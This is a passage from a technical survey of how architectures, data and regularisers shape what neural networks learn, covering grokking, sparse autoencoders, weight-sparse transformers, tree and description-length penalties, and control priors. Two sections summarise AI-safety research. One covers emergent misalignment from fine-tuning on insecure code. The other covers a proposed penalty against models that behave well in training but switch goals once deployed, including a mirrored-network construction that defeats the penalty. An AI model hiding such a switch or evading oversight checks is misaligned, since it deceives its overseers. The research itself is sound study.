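Teney and colleagues then checked whether the bias of random networks carries over to trained ones. The task was to add several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and report whether the remainder after dividing the sum by M was at most M/2. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each activation. The best constant was larger for the harder versions.

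The same constant also influenced which of two cues a network used. In another test, each training image contained a handwritten digit and a coloured band, and both predicted the target value. Networks with a small constant relied on the colour, which has the simpler relation to the target. Networks with a medium constant relied more on the digit, but those with a large constant were worse at using the digit than those with a medium one. Engineers can therefore use the constant to control the bias, but complexity alone doesn't fully describe that bias. Some activations failed on the addition task at every setting, even when their complexity seemed to match the target's.

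The effect also appeared in an untrained GPT-2. Its random weights produced repetitive, easily compressed sequences of tokens, and replacing its activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex. Most of the other networks were small, so it isn't clear how much this effect contributes to the bias in a large trained model.

### Searching for easy functions

With sampling, researchers only learn about the properties they choose to measure, such as compressibility. In 2023 Will Dorrell, Maria Yuffa and Peter Latham proposed a method that searches directly for the functions a network favours. A second network, the meta-learner, assigns an output to every input. The network under study, the learner, trains on some of these pairs and predicts the outputs for the remaining inputs. Gradient descent adjusts the meta-learner to reduce the learner's prediction error. After many rounds,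 the meta-learner has found a function that the learner generalises well from few examples. The search has to exclude trivial functions, such as constants, and it can find more functions if each new one has to differ from the earlier ones.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the method on linear and kernel regression, where the bias is already known, and the method recovered it. In kernel regression, the easiest functions to learn are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which an L2 penalty also shrinks least. The method also worked on spiking networks, which imitate the pulses of biological neurons and have no formula for their bias. But it produces example functions rather than a description of the bias, so a person still has to work out what the functions have in common.

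### Fine-tuning on small tasks

For a large pretrained model, a more practical test is to fine-tune it on a few examples and see how it extrapolates. Keyon Vafa and colleagues developed this idea into the inductive bias probe in 2025. The tester picks a structure the model might have learned, such as the physical state of a planetary system, then generates many small datasets whose outputs depend only on that state and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each. If the model's bias matches the structure, the model should give similar outputs for inputs that share a state and different outputs for inputs that don't.

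One test used a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of simulated planets. After researchers fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best described the predicted forces made no physical sense, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Models trained on Othello tended to treat two positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves, even when the boards differed.

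The probe measures the combined effect of the pretraining data, architecture, optimiser and regulariser. A model that fails to extrapolate with Newton's law may have been trained on the wrong data, or its architecture may favour other rules. To isolate the effect of weight decay, we would have to train two models that differ only in their decay and probe both. The functions that a meta-learner finds also reflect this combined effect, so we would need the same comparison there.

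### Two solutions to modular addition

In some tasks, researchers know two rival solutions and can watch a network move from one to the other. The standard example is modular addition, where the network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. It trains on perhaps 30 per cent of all pairs and soon gets these right, while doing no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rises to nearly 100 per cent over a few thousand steps, a delayed improvement called grokking.

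The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes how the network at first behaves like a lookup table of memorised answers. Later, its weights implement an algorithm that places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a clock face, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. The network adds the angles using sines and cosines at several frequencies, which reinforce one another only at the correct answer.

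Both solutions fit the training pairs, so the training data can't explain the switch on their own.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained the switch by how heavily weight decay penalises each solution. They use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, the scores a classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities. As with a classifier's last layer, the loss favours larger logits, but weight decay penalises the larger weights needed to produce them. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm.

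Suppose the general circuit needs a norm of 1 to produce a logit of 1 and the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2. The two circuits use separate weights, and their logits add up. If logits grow in proportion to the weights, a logit of 5 requires a squared norm of 25 from the general circuit alone or 100 from the memorising circuit alone. The smallest possible squared norm is 16 + 4 = 20, with the general circuit contributing 4 to the logit and the memorising circuit contributing 1. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights quadruples the logits, so each circuit's squared norm grows in proportion to its logit. The general circuit alone then requires a squared norm of 5, the memorising circuit alone requires 20, and any mixture requires more than 5. Weight decay therefore favours the more efficient general circuit in both cases, but whether any memorisation remains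 depends on the number of layers.

Efficiency explains why the network ends up relying on the general circuit, but the delay occurs only if that circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation that represented the two circuits as fixed lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When both were equally fast to learn, the test loss fell along with the training loss, without a delay. When the general circuit was less efficient, the test loss stayed high.

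Memorisation becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because a memorising circuit must store each new example and its norm increases. The general circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so it becomes the more efficient of the two above a critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues predicted two new effects from this. If a network that has grokked continues training on a much smaller dataset, it should go back to memorising and lose its accuracy on new inputs. Near the critical size, a network could end with a mixture of both circuits. Their experiments produced both effects, including a network that levelled off at 83 per cent test accuracy.

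So the same weight decay can favour either solution. The theory also predicts that the strength of the decay doesn't change the critical dataset size, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Stronger decay should make grokking happen sooner without making it possible on a smaller dataset. An engineer whose dataset is below the critical size would have to add data to get the general solution.

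### Grokking without weight decay

Penalties other than L2 can also lead to grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a small ReLU network on addition modulo 97, using 40 per cent of the pairs. Grokking occurred with an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty and a penalty on the sum of the singular values of the weight matrices. In each case, the delay before the network generalised was longer when the learning rate or penalty strength was smaller.

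Their theorem describes the same two phases that Whittle and colleagues found with weak penalties, a quick fit followed by a slow drift, and gives the length of the drift. The penalty moves the weights by an amount proportional to ηλ per step, so the drift lasts on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. Halving both η and λ makes it four times as long. The theorem requires small values of η and λ and a condition on the loss around the starting weights. It predicts better performance on new inputs only if the penalty favours a solution that generalises.

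The earlier linear model shows both phases when trained on one example with inputs 1 and 2 and target 2. We assume the true rule is that the output equals the second input, so the correct coefficients are (0, 1). We start from zero, use half the squared error, and set η to 0.1 and the L1 strength λ to 0.001. After about 20 steps, the model fits the example with coefficients close to (0.4, 0.8), which are wrong for most other inputs. The L1 penalty then lowers the first coefficient by 0.4ηλ, or 0.00004, at each step. This coefficient reaches zero after about 10,000 steps, and the model then matches the true rule. With an L2 penalty of the same strength, the coefficients would stay near (0.4, 0.8) however long the model trained.

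The length of the coefficient vector rises from 0.89 to 1 during this drift, even though the model improves. Earlier work used a falling L2 norm as a sign that a network was starting to generalise. Notsawo and colleagues found that the L2 norm grew in the modular addition network with the L1 penalty while test accuracy stayed high. A falling L2 norm is a useful sign only when the solution that generalises is also the one with small squared weights.

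Adding layers to a linear model can produce sparse or low-rank solutions with no explicit penalty, so grokking doesn't prove that an explicit regulariser was responsible. Testing this requires changing only the penalty and keeping everything else fixed, as experiments on modular addition have done.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuned language models can also fit the same training data in two different ways. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. A model could instead fit the data with a narrow solution, writing insecure code but otherwise behaving normally. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues argued, also in 2026, that the general, misaligned solution is easier to induce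 than the narrow one.

Circuit efficiency could explain such a preference if the general solution fit the data equally well with a smaller change to the weights. But how broadly the misalignment generalises depends heavily on the data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on harmful datasets, in 12 combinations of model and data, and tested them on 822 ordinary user prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each model's internal activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to more distant prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

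They grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best correlation, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. On three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer. This was not true of the insecure-code dataset, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern. The result suggests that the "general" solution weakens with distance from the training data.

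Changing only the format of the data also had a large effect. Li and colleagues, for example, rewrote bad medical advice as code to complete while keeping its content. Across their datasets, the less effective format produced misalignment about half as often as the other. They then tested an earlier claim that harmful datasets all produce the same internal direction of misalignment. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. A comparison of narrow and general solutions on one dataset may therefore not hold for another.

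*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to the data. With response lengths equalised, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed. Before the lengths were equalised, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from the difference in length.

These experiments are evidence about the combined bias of a pretrained model and its fine-tuning. They varied the data rather than the regulariser, so they don't show whether weight decay favours general misalignment.

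### Changing only the regulariser

To isolate the effect of a regulariser, we can train the same network with and without it. Glowacki did this with the penalty on changes in output when an observer moves, keeping the architecture, data and optimiser settings the same. Glowacki compared the networks' accuracy and how sharply the loss curves around each solution. The penalty reduced the curvature in the steepest direction to 8 per cent of its unpenalised value, and the total curvature to 12 per cent. The penalised network also lost less accuracy when noise distorted the measured momentum of the particles.

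A third test trained a smaller network to copy each solution's outputs. The smaller network copied the penalised network faster and with a lower final error, which Glowacki took as evidence that the penalised network computes a simpler function. But copying error also depends on the scale of the outputs, so a network with smaller outputs is easier to copy even if its function has the same shape. Curvature has a similar problem, because rescaling a ReLU's incoming and outgoing weights changes the curvature without changing the function.

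For these tests Glowacki used only the best of three training runs of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Both kinds of run also used weight decay, so the comparison measures only what the symmetry penalty adds to weight decay. Testing whether the penalty has the same effect on its own would require runs without weight decay.

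## Penalties on sparsity, tree size, explanations and description length

Unlike weight decay, dropout and early stopping, some regularisers target a property that a user could look for in the trained network. They penalise the number of connections in the network, the size of a decision tree that imitates it, its reliance on particular inputs, or the number of bits needed to describe it. But training can only lower a measure of such a property, and sometimes the measure falls without the network acquiring the property.

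### Why an L1 penalty shrinks what it keeps

Suppose a number a would equal v if only the fit mattered, where v is positive. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, training minimises

½(a − v)² + λ|a|.

For positive a, the slope of this expression is a − v + λ, so the minimum is at a = v − λ, or at zero if v is smaller than λ. With v = 1 and λ = 0.1, a is 0.9. With the same λ, a value of 0.05 becomes exactly 0, which is the sparsity we want, but every value above 0.1 also shrinks by 0.1. A value of 0.2 loses half its size, while a value of 5 loses only 2 per cent.

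This shrinkage was a problem for sparse autoencoders, small networks that split another network's internal activity into features. They approximate the activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a strength. Ideally, each direction corresponds to a concept. Early versions combined a squared reconstruction error with an L1 penalty on the strengths, so the calculation above applies to them. The reconstructed activity is too weak, and weakly active features lose the largest fraction of their strength. If the reconstruction replaces the original activity, the network's later layers receive weaker signals than they did in training.

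Later designs avoid the shrinkage. Some keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. The JumpReLU activation, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed for sparse autoencoders in 2024, outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

A sparse autoencoder can also lower the L1 penalty without becoming sparser. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so training has to hold the length of the directions constant. With constant lengths, the penalty still favours adding a merged feature for two perpendicular features that often appear together, even if the two correspond to separate concepts. If each has strength 1, representing them separately gives an L1 penalty of 2, while a single feature that points halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41.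 Counting active features instead of summing their strengths also favours the merged feature, because it counts as one and the separate features count as two.

Sparsity may not require a learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that a language model's ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the features of sparse autoencoders.

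### Transformers with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, instead of looking for sparse features in a finished model. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which should make it easier to trace how the model computes an answer.

After every AdamW step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, instead of using an L1 penalty. The share of weights they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This method doesn't shrink the remaining weights as an L1 penalty would, although AdamW's ordinary weight decay still does. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero. When they tried a differentiable penalty on the number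 of nonzero weights instead, the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity they tested.

The models are small transformers, mostly with eight layers, trained on Python code. To measure how interpretable they are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well. The search learns a mask that keeps or deletes each node, minimising a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes kept. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's shared internal signal, and deleting it means freezing it at its average value over the training data. They usually stopped the search at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to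 a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

The circuits in the sparse model have about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where the model has to close it.

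Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a second tests whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the size of the circuit, because Gao and colleagues predicted the error from their explanation, on inputs they hadn't used to find that explanation.

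The components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. The bracket circuit is less isolated. Its six channels have 283 connections, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. They studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

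The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units built for dense blocks of numbers, which handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but raises its loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that models of this kind will never match the efficiency of dense ones.

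Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activity and that of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They call these results preliminary.

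### Whether sparse weights make a model simpler

The training procedure guarantees that most weights are zero, but users also want a short and correct account of how the model produces its answers. Leo Gao's later post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* connects the two by explaining that sparse weights imply sparse circuits if we treat the model's neurons and channels as its features. If a concept is spread over several neurons that also have other functions, the connections between concepts can still be dense. Gao and colleagues found some of this spreading in their circuits, particularly for the harder tasks.

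The circuits may also misdescribe the model. Freezing a node at its average is a fairly weak test of whether the node matters. The circuits did not fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values from other inputs and checks that values with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results and argues that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". The search could contribute to this problem, because it favours small circuits that get the right answers, whether or not the full model gets them the same way. The brackets experiment is evidence against such a mismatch for one circuit, since the full model failed as predicted from the circuit.

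Results on single weights are more encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far higher proportion than in dense models.

Sparsity added after training may not have the same benefits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined a vision transformer after pruning, which removes weights from a trained model. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for recognising each class were no smaller and shared just as many parts. The pruned model would have looked easier to understand if judged by its weights alone. The models and tasks differ too much from those of Gao and colleagues for a direct comparison, but one plausible explanation is that a model can reorganise its computation around sparse connections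 only while it is learning.

### Decision trees that imitate the network

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above some number, then gives a prediction. People can follow a small tree by hand. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) therefore penalised networks whose decisions would take a large tree to imitate.

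Calculating the penalty for a given set of weights involves running the network on the training examples, rounding its outputs to yes or no, and fitting a decision tree to those answers. The penalty is the average number of questions needed to classify an example with the tree. If the tree needs one question to classify 80 per cent of patients and three to classify the rest, the penalty is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

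Gradient descent can't minimise this number directly, because fitting a tree isn't differentiable. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network, which is differentiable, to predict the penalty from the first network's weights, so that training could follow its gradient instead. They collected pairs of weights and true penalties from recent stages of training, and added pairs from random weights and from separate runs without the penalty. They updated the second network only once every 25 passes through the data, so the average pass on a speech task took 2,191 seconds, compared with 2,116 for an L2 penalty.

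They tested the penalty mainly on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On an artificial task, networks with the tree penalty reached an AUC of about 0.9 with trees that used 10 questions on average. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) Networks with L1 or L2 penalties needed trees that used more than 25 questions to do as well. On data from patients with sepsis in intensive care, the tree penalty raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 over L1 and L2 when the trees used between 2 and 10 questions.

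A sepsis specialist thought the tree for predicting the need for a ventilator was sensible, because it used measures of breathing. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital was odd, because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with organ failure. The doctor could use this to question the model, which is much harder with a list of weights.

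But the tree only approximates the network. The two agreed on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases, depending on the task, and agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital. On that task, the tree gave a different answer from the network for about one patient in five, so its questions can't explain the network's predictions for those patients. The networks also usually predicted better than decision trees of similar size trained directly on the data, and some of that advantage may come from the cases where the network and its tree disagree.

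The penalty counts the questions in the tree but not the tree's errors in imitating the network. If a network's decisions are too irregular for any tree of reasonable size to fit, the fitting procedure may prune the tree to a few questions, and the penalty will be low even though the tree imitates the network badly. The agreement scores suggest that this mostly didn't happen in these experiments, but a user has to check agreement separately. The penalty also depends only on the training inputs, so it doesn't ensure that the tree matches the network for unusual patients.

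When one tree is a poor fit, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) lets the network resemble a different small tree in each of several contexts that people define in advance. This helps if the contexts are meaningful to the user, but the user then has to read several trees instead of one.

### Penalties on explanations

Sometimes we know that an input should not matter. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma raises the danger, but patients with asthma did well in the data because hospitals had given them better care.

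Ross and colleagues mark such inputs and penalise the network for responding to them. Let A be 1 where input d is irrelevant for example n and 0 elsewhere, and let ŷ be the network's probability for each class k. The penalty is

λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )².

The derivative measures how much the log probabilities change when the input changes slightly. Inputs without a mark carry no penalty.

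In one test, they added a small grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6 per cent accurate on the training images and 55 per cent accurate on the test images. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant reached about 96 per cent on the test images, matching one trained on images without squares. In a smaller artificial test, marking about 5 per cent of the training examples was enough to switch a network from one valid rule to another. Fifty marked examples, or 0.2 per cent, were enough if every training batch included some of them.

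The strength λ₁ is difficult to tune on held-out data from the same source, because these data also contain the misleading grey squares, so a network that relies on the squares still scores very well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are of similar size.

Their method can also work without marks. After training one network, they train another with a penalty for relying on the inputs that most strongly affected the first, then repeat. In the digits test, the second network ignored the squares, but a later one used them again, so someone still has to judge which network relies on the right inputs.

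This penalty is easier to interpret than weight decay, but it only measures the response to very small changes in the input. Suppose a marked input is always 0 or 1, and a ReLU network computes a difference between two class scores that is −4 for input values up to 0.4, rises to 4 at 0.6, and stays there. The slope is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero, yet changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the probability of one class from 2 to 98 per cent. With two classes, the penalty is also zero wherever both classes have a probability of one half, because the changes in their log probabilities cancel.

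The digits experiment is convincing because it tested directly whether the network used the squares, by randomising them, rather than relying on the gradient to judge success. The penalised network passed. To run a similar test for a real confounder such as asthma, we would need data in which the misleading connection is absent.

### Training trace priors

The forum post *Training Trace Priors* proposes penalising parts of a model that training never exercises. It addresses a worry that is harder to test, namely that a model might behave well throughout training and then pursue a different goal once people use it. Such a model would seem to need some internal part that decides when to switch, and this part would stay inactive during training.

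It describes the idea for circuits of logic gates that output 0 or 1. One version of the penalty is lowest when every gate outputs 1 on half of the training examples. This would penalise a gate that recognises something rare, so the preferred version only requires every gate to output 0 and 1 a minimum number of times each. In *training trace priors and speed priors*, a related post, the penalty applies to gates whose output is constant during training.

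A commenter showed how a network could satisfy the stricter, half-and-half version without becoming any safer. The new network contains two copies of the original and randomly selects one to produce the output for each input. Every neuron in the other copy does the opposite of its counterpart, and the network discards that copy's result. A neuron that would normally be active on 1 per cent of examples is now active on 1 per cent of the examples where its copy is selected and 99 per cent of the others, or 50 per cent overall. A hidden switch that never turns on during training similarly goes from 0 to 50 per cent. Every neuron is therefore active half the time, but the network computes the same function as the original, including any hidden behaviour, and is twice as large.

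The proposal's author agreed that the construction works. A penalty on size would catch the doubling, but the author was more worried about evasions that add less to the network. For example, a network might work like an interpreter that runs a program step by step. The check for whether training has ended could then happen in different parts of the network for different inputs, so no single part would look unused. Weight decay, which another commenter suggested for removing unused weights, has the same weakness because every weight is sometimes used.

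The property may also be the wrong one. A model that has learned to add single digits can add larger numbers with the same mechanism, so new behaviour doesn't always need an unused part. Early in training, almost any random network violates the half-and-half penalty. The commenter expected training to first find an arrangement that satisfies the penalty, after which the penalty would no longer separate harmful models from harmless ones. None of this comes from an experiment, but the mirrored network shows that the penalty can't guarantee the property.

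### Description length

Sparsity and small weights are both attempts to capture how complex a network is, and both leave a loophole. A single weight with enough decimal places could store an entire book. It would count as one connection, and it could be as close to zero as we like. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, closes this loophole by counting bits. It chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

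|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data with its help. H can be anything we can write down in a code, including a program. For a network that predicts the next symbol, |D:H| is the usual cross-entropy loss in bits. A symbol to which the network gives a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1.

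A hypothesis that memorises the data makes |D:H| small but |H| large, while one that is too simple makes |H| small but |D:H| large. Both terms are in bits, so they can be added without choosing a weight λ. A code of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so |H| is also the negative base-2 logarithm of the hypothesis's prior probability.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) describe a network by listing its units, their activation functions, their connections and their weights. They write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, has a much longer code than 0.1, or 1/10, even though its L1 or L2 penalty is lower.

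### Starting from perfect solutions

Abudy and colleagues tested whether different regularisers keep a correct solution once a network has it. They used six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules:

- aⁿbⁿ, a number of a's followed by the same number of b's
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the same with three letters
- Dyck-1, correctly matched brackets of one kind
- Dyck-2, correctly matched brackets of two kinds
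- nested sums such as ((1+1)+1)
- a tiny fragment of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

For each language they had a small recurrent network, which they called the golden network, whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. They included it in the starting population of a search. If an objective is suitable, the search should end with the golden network or one at least as good.

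The number of bits changes in jumps as a weight changes, so gradient descent can't minimise it. The networks were therefore trained with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score best. The changes could add or remove units and connections as well as alter weights. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient-descent runs finished in under an hour on a personal computer.

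The table gives the percentage by which each final network's test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum. In the runs without a penalty, a network's description length could be at most three times that of the golden network.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
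| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| English fragment | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The networks chosen with L1, L2 or no penalty fitted the training strings better than the golden network did but usually did worse on the test strings, so they had overfitted. Many of them gave zero probability to a symbol that the language allows, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues therefore replaced each zero with a tiny probability, and the larger percentages depend partly on that choice.

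When the search could change only the weights, the gaps on the easier languages almost disappeared. On aⁿbⁿ, all four methods were within 0.2 per cent of the optimum. The methods still differed widely on the English fragment, where the gap from the optimum was 0.8 per cent for description length, 12.7 per cent for L1 and 39.3 per cent for L2.

Minimising description length didn't always keep the perfect solution either. For Dyck-2, the search shortened the network from 579 to 327 bits, while the description of the training data grew from about 2,122 to 2,130 bits. The total fell by 243 bits, so the shorter network scored better on the objective, although its predictions were 2 per cent worse than the optimum. If the loss of fit grows in proportion to the data, the golden network would need about 29 times as many training strings to score better. The network chosen for the English fragment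 was also shorter than the golden one, and it gave zero probability to something the language allows.

Abudy and colleagues also trained three of the golden networks by gradient descent, with no penalty or with an L1 or L2 penalty. Without a penalty, the networks hardly moved from the optimum. For Dyck-1, the gap went from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent, whereas L1 raised it to 5.0 per cent and L2 to 4.4 per cent. Some drift is unavoidable with an L2 penalty, because its gradient is zero only when every weight is zero, so it pulls even a perfect network away from its solution. But the training loss also rose in most of these runs, which suggests that the penalty was too strong at λ = 1, the only strength they tried.

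The results support the claim that description length suits tasks with exact rules better than L1 or L2 does, but they come from a single random seed and very small networks. The test strings for the two bracket languages had at most 10 symbols, so they provide little evidence about deep nesting. Abudy and colleagues report that some of the chosen networks effectively implement counters and stacks, the mechanisms these languages require. They expect shorter networks to be easier to analyse but didn't test this with people.

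### Description length in larger networks

To use description length with large networks, we need a version that gradient descent can minimise. We could learn a stand-in like the one for decision trees, since we can calculate |H| for any given network. But almost every small change to a weight turns a short fraction into a long one. In the gradient-descent runs of Abudy and colleagues, the weights of the golden network for Dyck-1 went from 148 bits to nearly 5,000, even without a penalty, while its predictions barely changed. A useful stand-in would have to give those two networks nearly equal values. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes description-length objectives for transformers, which Abudy and colleagues had not tested.

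Another approach, prequential coding, avoids describing the network. A model predicts each batch of data before training on it, and we add up the bits needed to encode each batch. A receiver who runs the same training procedure can decode every batch in turn, so we never have to send the weights. The total is small if the model learns from few examples. It measures how well a model and its training procedure compress the data, and we can calculate it for networks of any size. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) applies prequential coding to fine-tuning.

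Researchers had long suspected that this total includes, in some sense, the description length of the final network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this, in which the prequential regret, roughly the extra bits compared with encoding the data using the final network, is an upper bound on the description length of that network's weights. But the theorem measures that length with a code based on the weights that training tends to produce, so a network that training often finds can have a short description even if a person would need thousands of numbers to write it down.

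## Programs as part of the learned model

Some regularisers involve a program that a person can read. A penalty can pull the network towards a fixed program, or training can be required to produce one. Most of this work comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns a policy, a function from its situation to its action.

### Mixing a network with a hand-written controller

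Engineers can often write a usable but mediocre controller for a car or a robot. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, averaged the actions of such a controller with those of a neural network. In situation s, the agent takes the action

u(s) = 1/(1 + λ) · u_net(s) + λ/(1 + λ) · u_prior(s).

If the network's steering output is 0.6 and the controller's is 0.2, the agent steers at 0.4 when λ is 1 and at 0.28 when λ is 4.

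This average solves a penalised problem. Suppose we want an action close to the network's, with a penalty on the squared distance from the controller's:

(u − u_net)² + λ(u − u_prior)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (u − u_net) + λ(u − u_prior) = 0, and solving for u gives the average above. So λ is the strength of a penalty on the policy's actions, not on its weights. The penalty pulls the policy towards the controller, called a control prior, which an engineer can read.

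The main benefit is more reliable training. Reinforcement learning estimates its gradients from a limited number of noisy trials, so two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different policies. The mixture multiplies the network's contribution by 1/(1 + λ), which multiplies the variance from that contribution by 1/(1 + λ)². At λ = 1 this variance falls to a quarter, and at λ = 4 to a twenty-fifth.

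The price is a bias towards the controller. If the network on its own would learn the best action, the mixture misses that action by λ/(1 + λ) of the distance between it and the controller's action, or half the distance at λ = 1. This is an upper limit, because the network trains inside the mixture and can compensate. To steer at 0.6 in the example, it would have to output 1.0 at λ = 1 and 2.2 at λ = 4. If steering only runs from −1 to 1, the second is impossible, and the mixed action always lies between −0.04 and 0.36. We can therefore calculate in advance how far the trained policy can depart from the controller. (Cheng and colleagues state the limit for a distance between probability distributions, but their proof averages the probabilities of actions, while the method averages the actions themselves. The version for single actions avoids this problem.)

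The experiments covered balancing a pole on a cart, following other cars on a road, and racing in a simulator called TORCS, with five or six runs per setting. The controller for the pole came from a model with errors of about 60 per cent in the masses and lengths. The best fixed λ was about 4 for the pole and 5 for car-following. With a smaller λ, the results were worse and varied more between runs, and with a larger one, the policy could hardly improve on the controller. In the racing task, the best policy came from a version that raised λ whenever the network predicted future rewards badly.

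Cheng and colleagues got lower rewards when they trained directly on the penalised objective instead of averaging the actions, and the variance stayed high, even though both methods have the same optimum. Averaging needs a reasonable controller, and they did not determine how bad a controller can be before it stops helping.

### Staying close to a reference model

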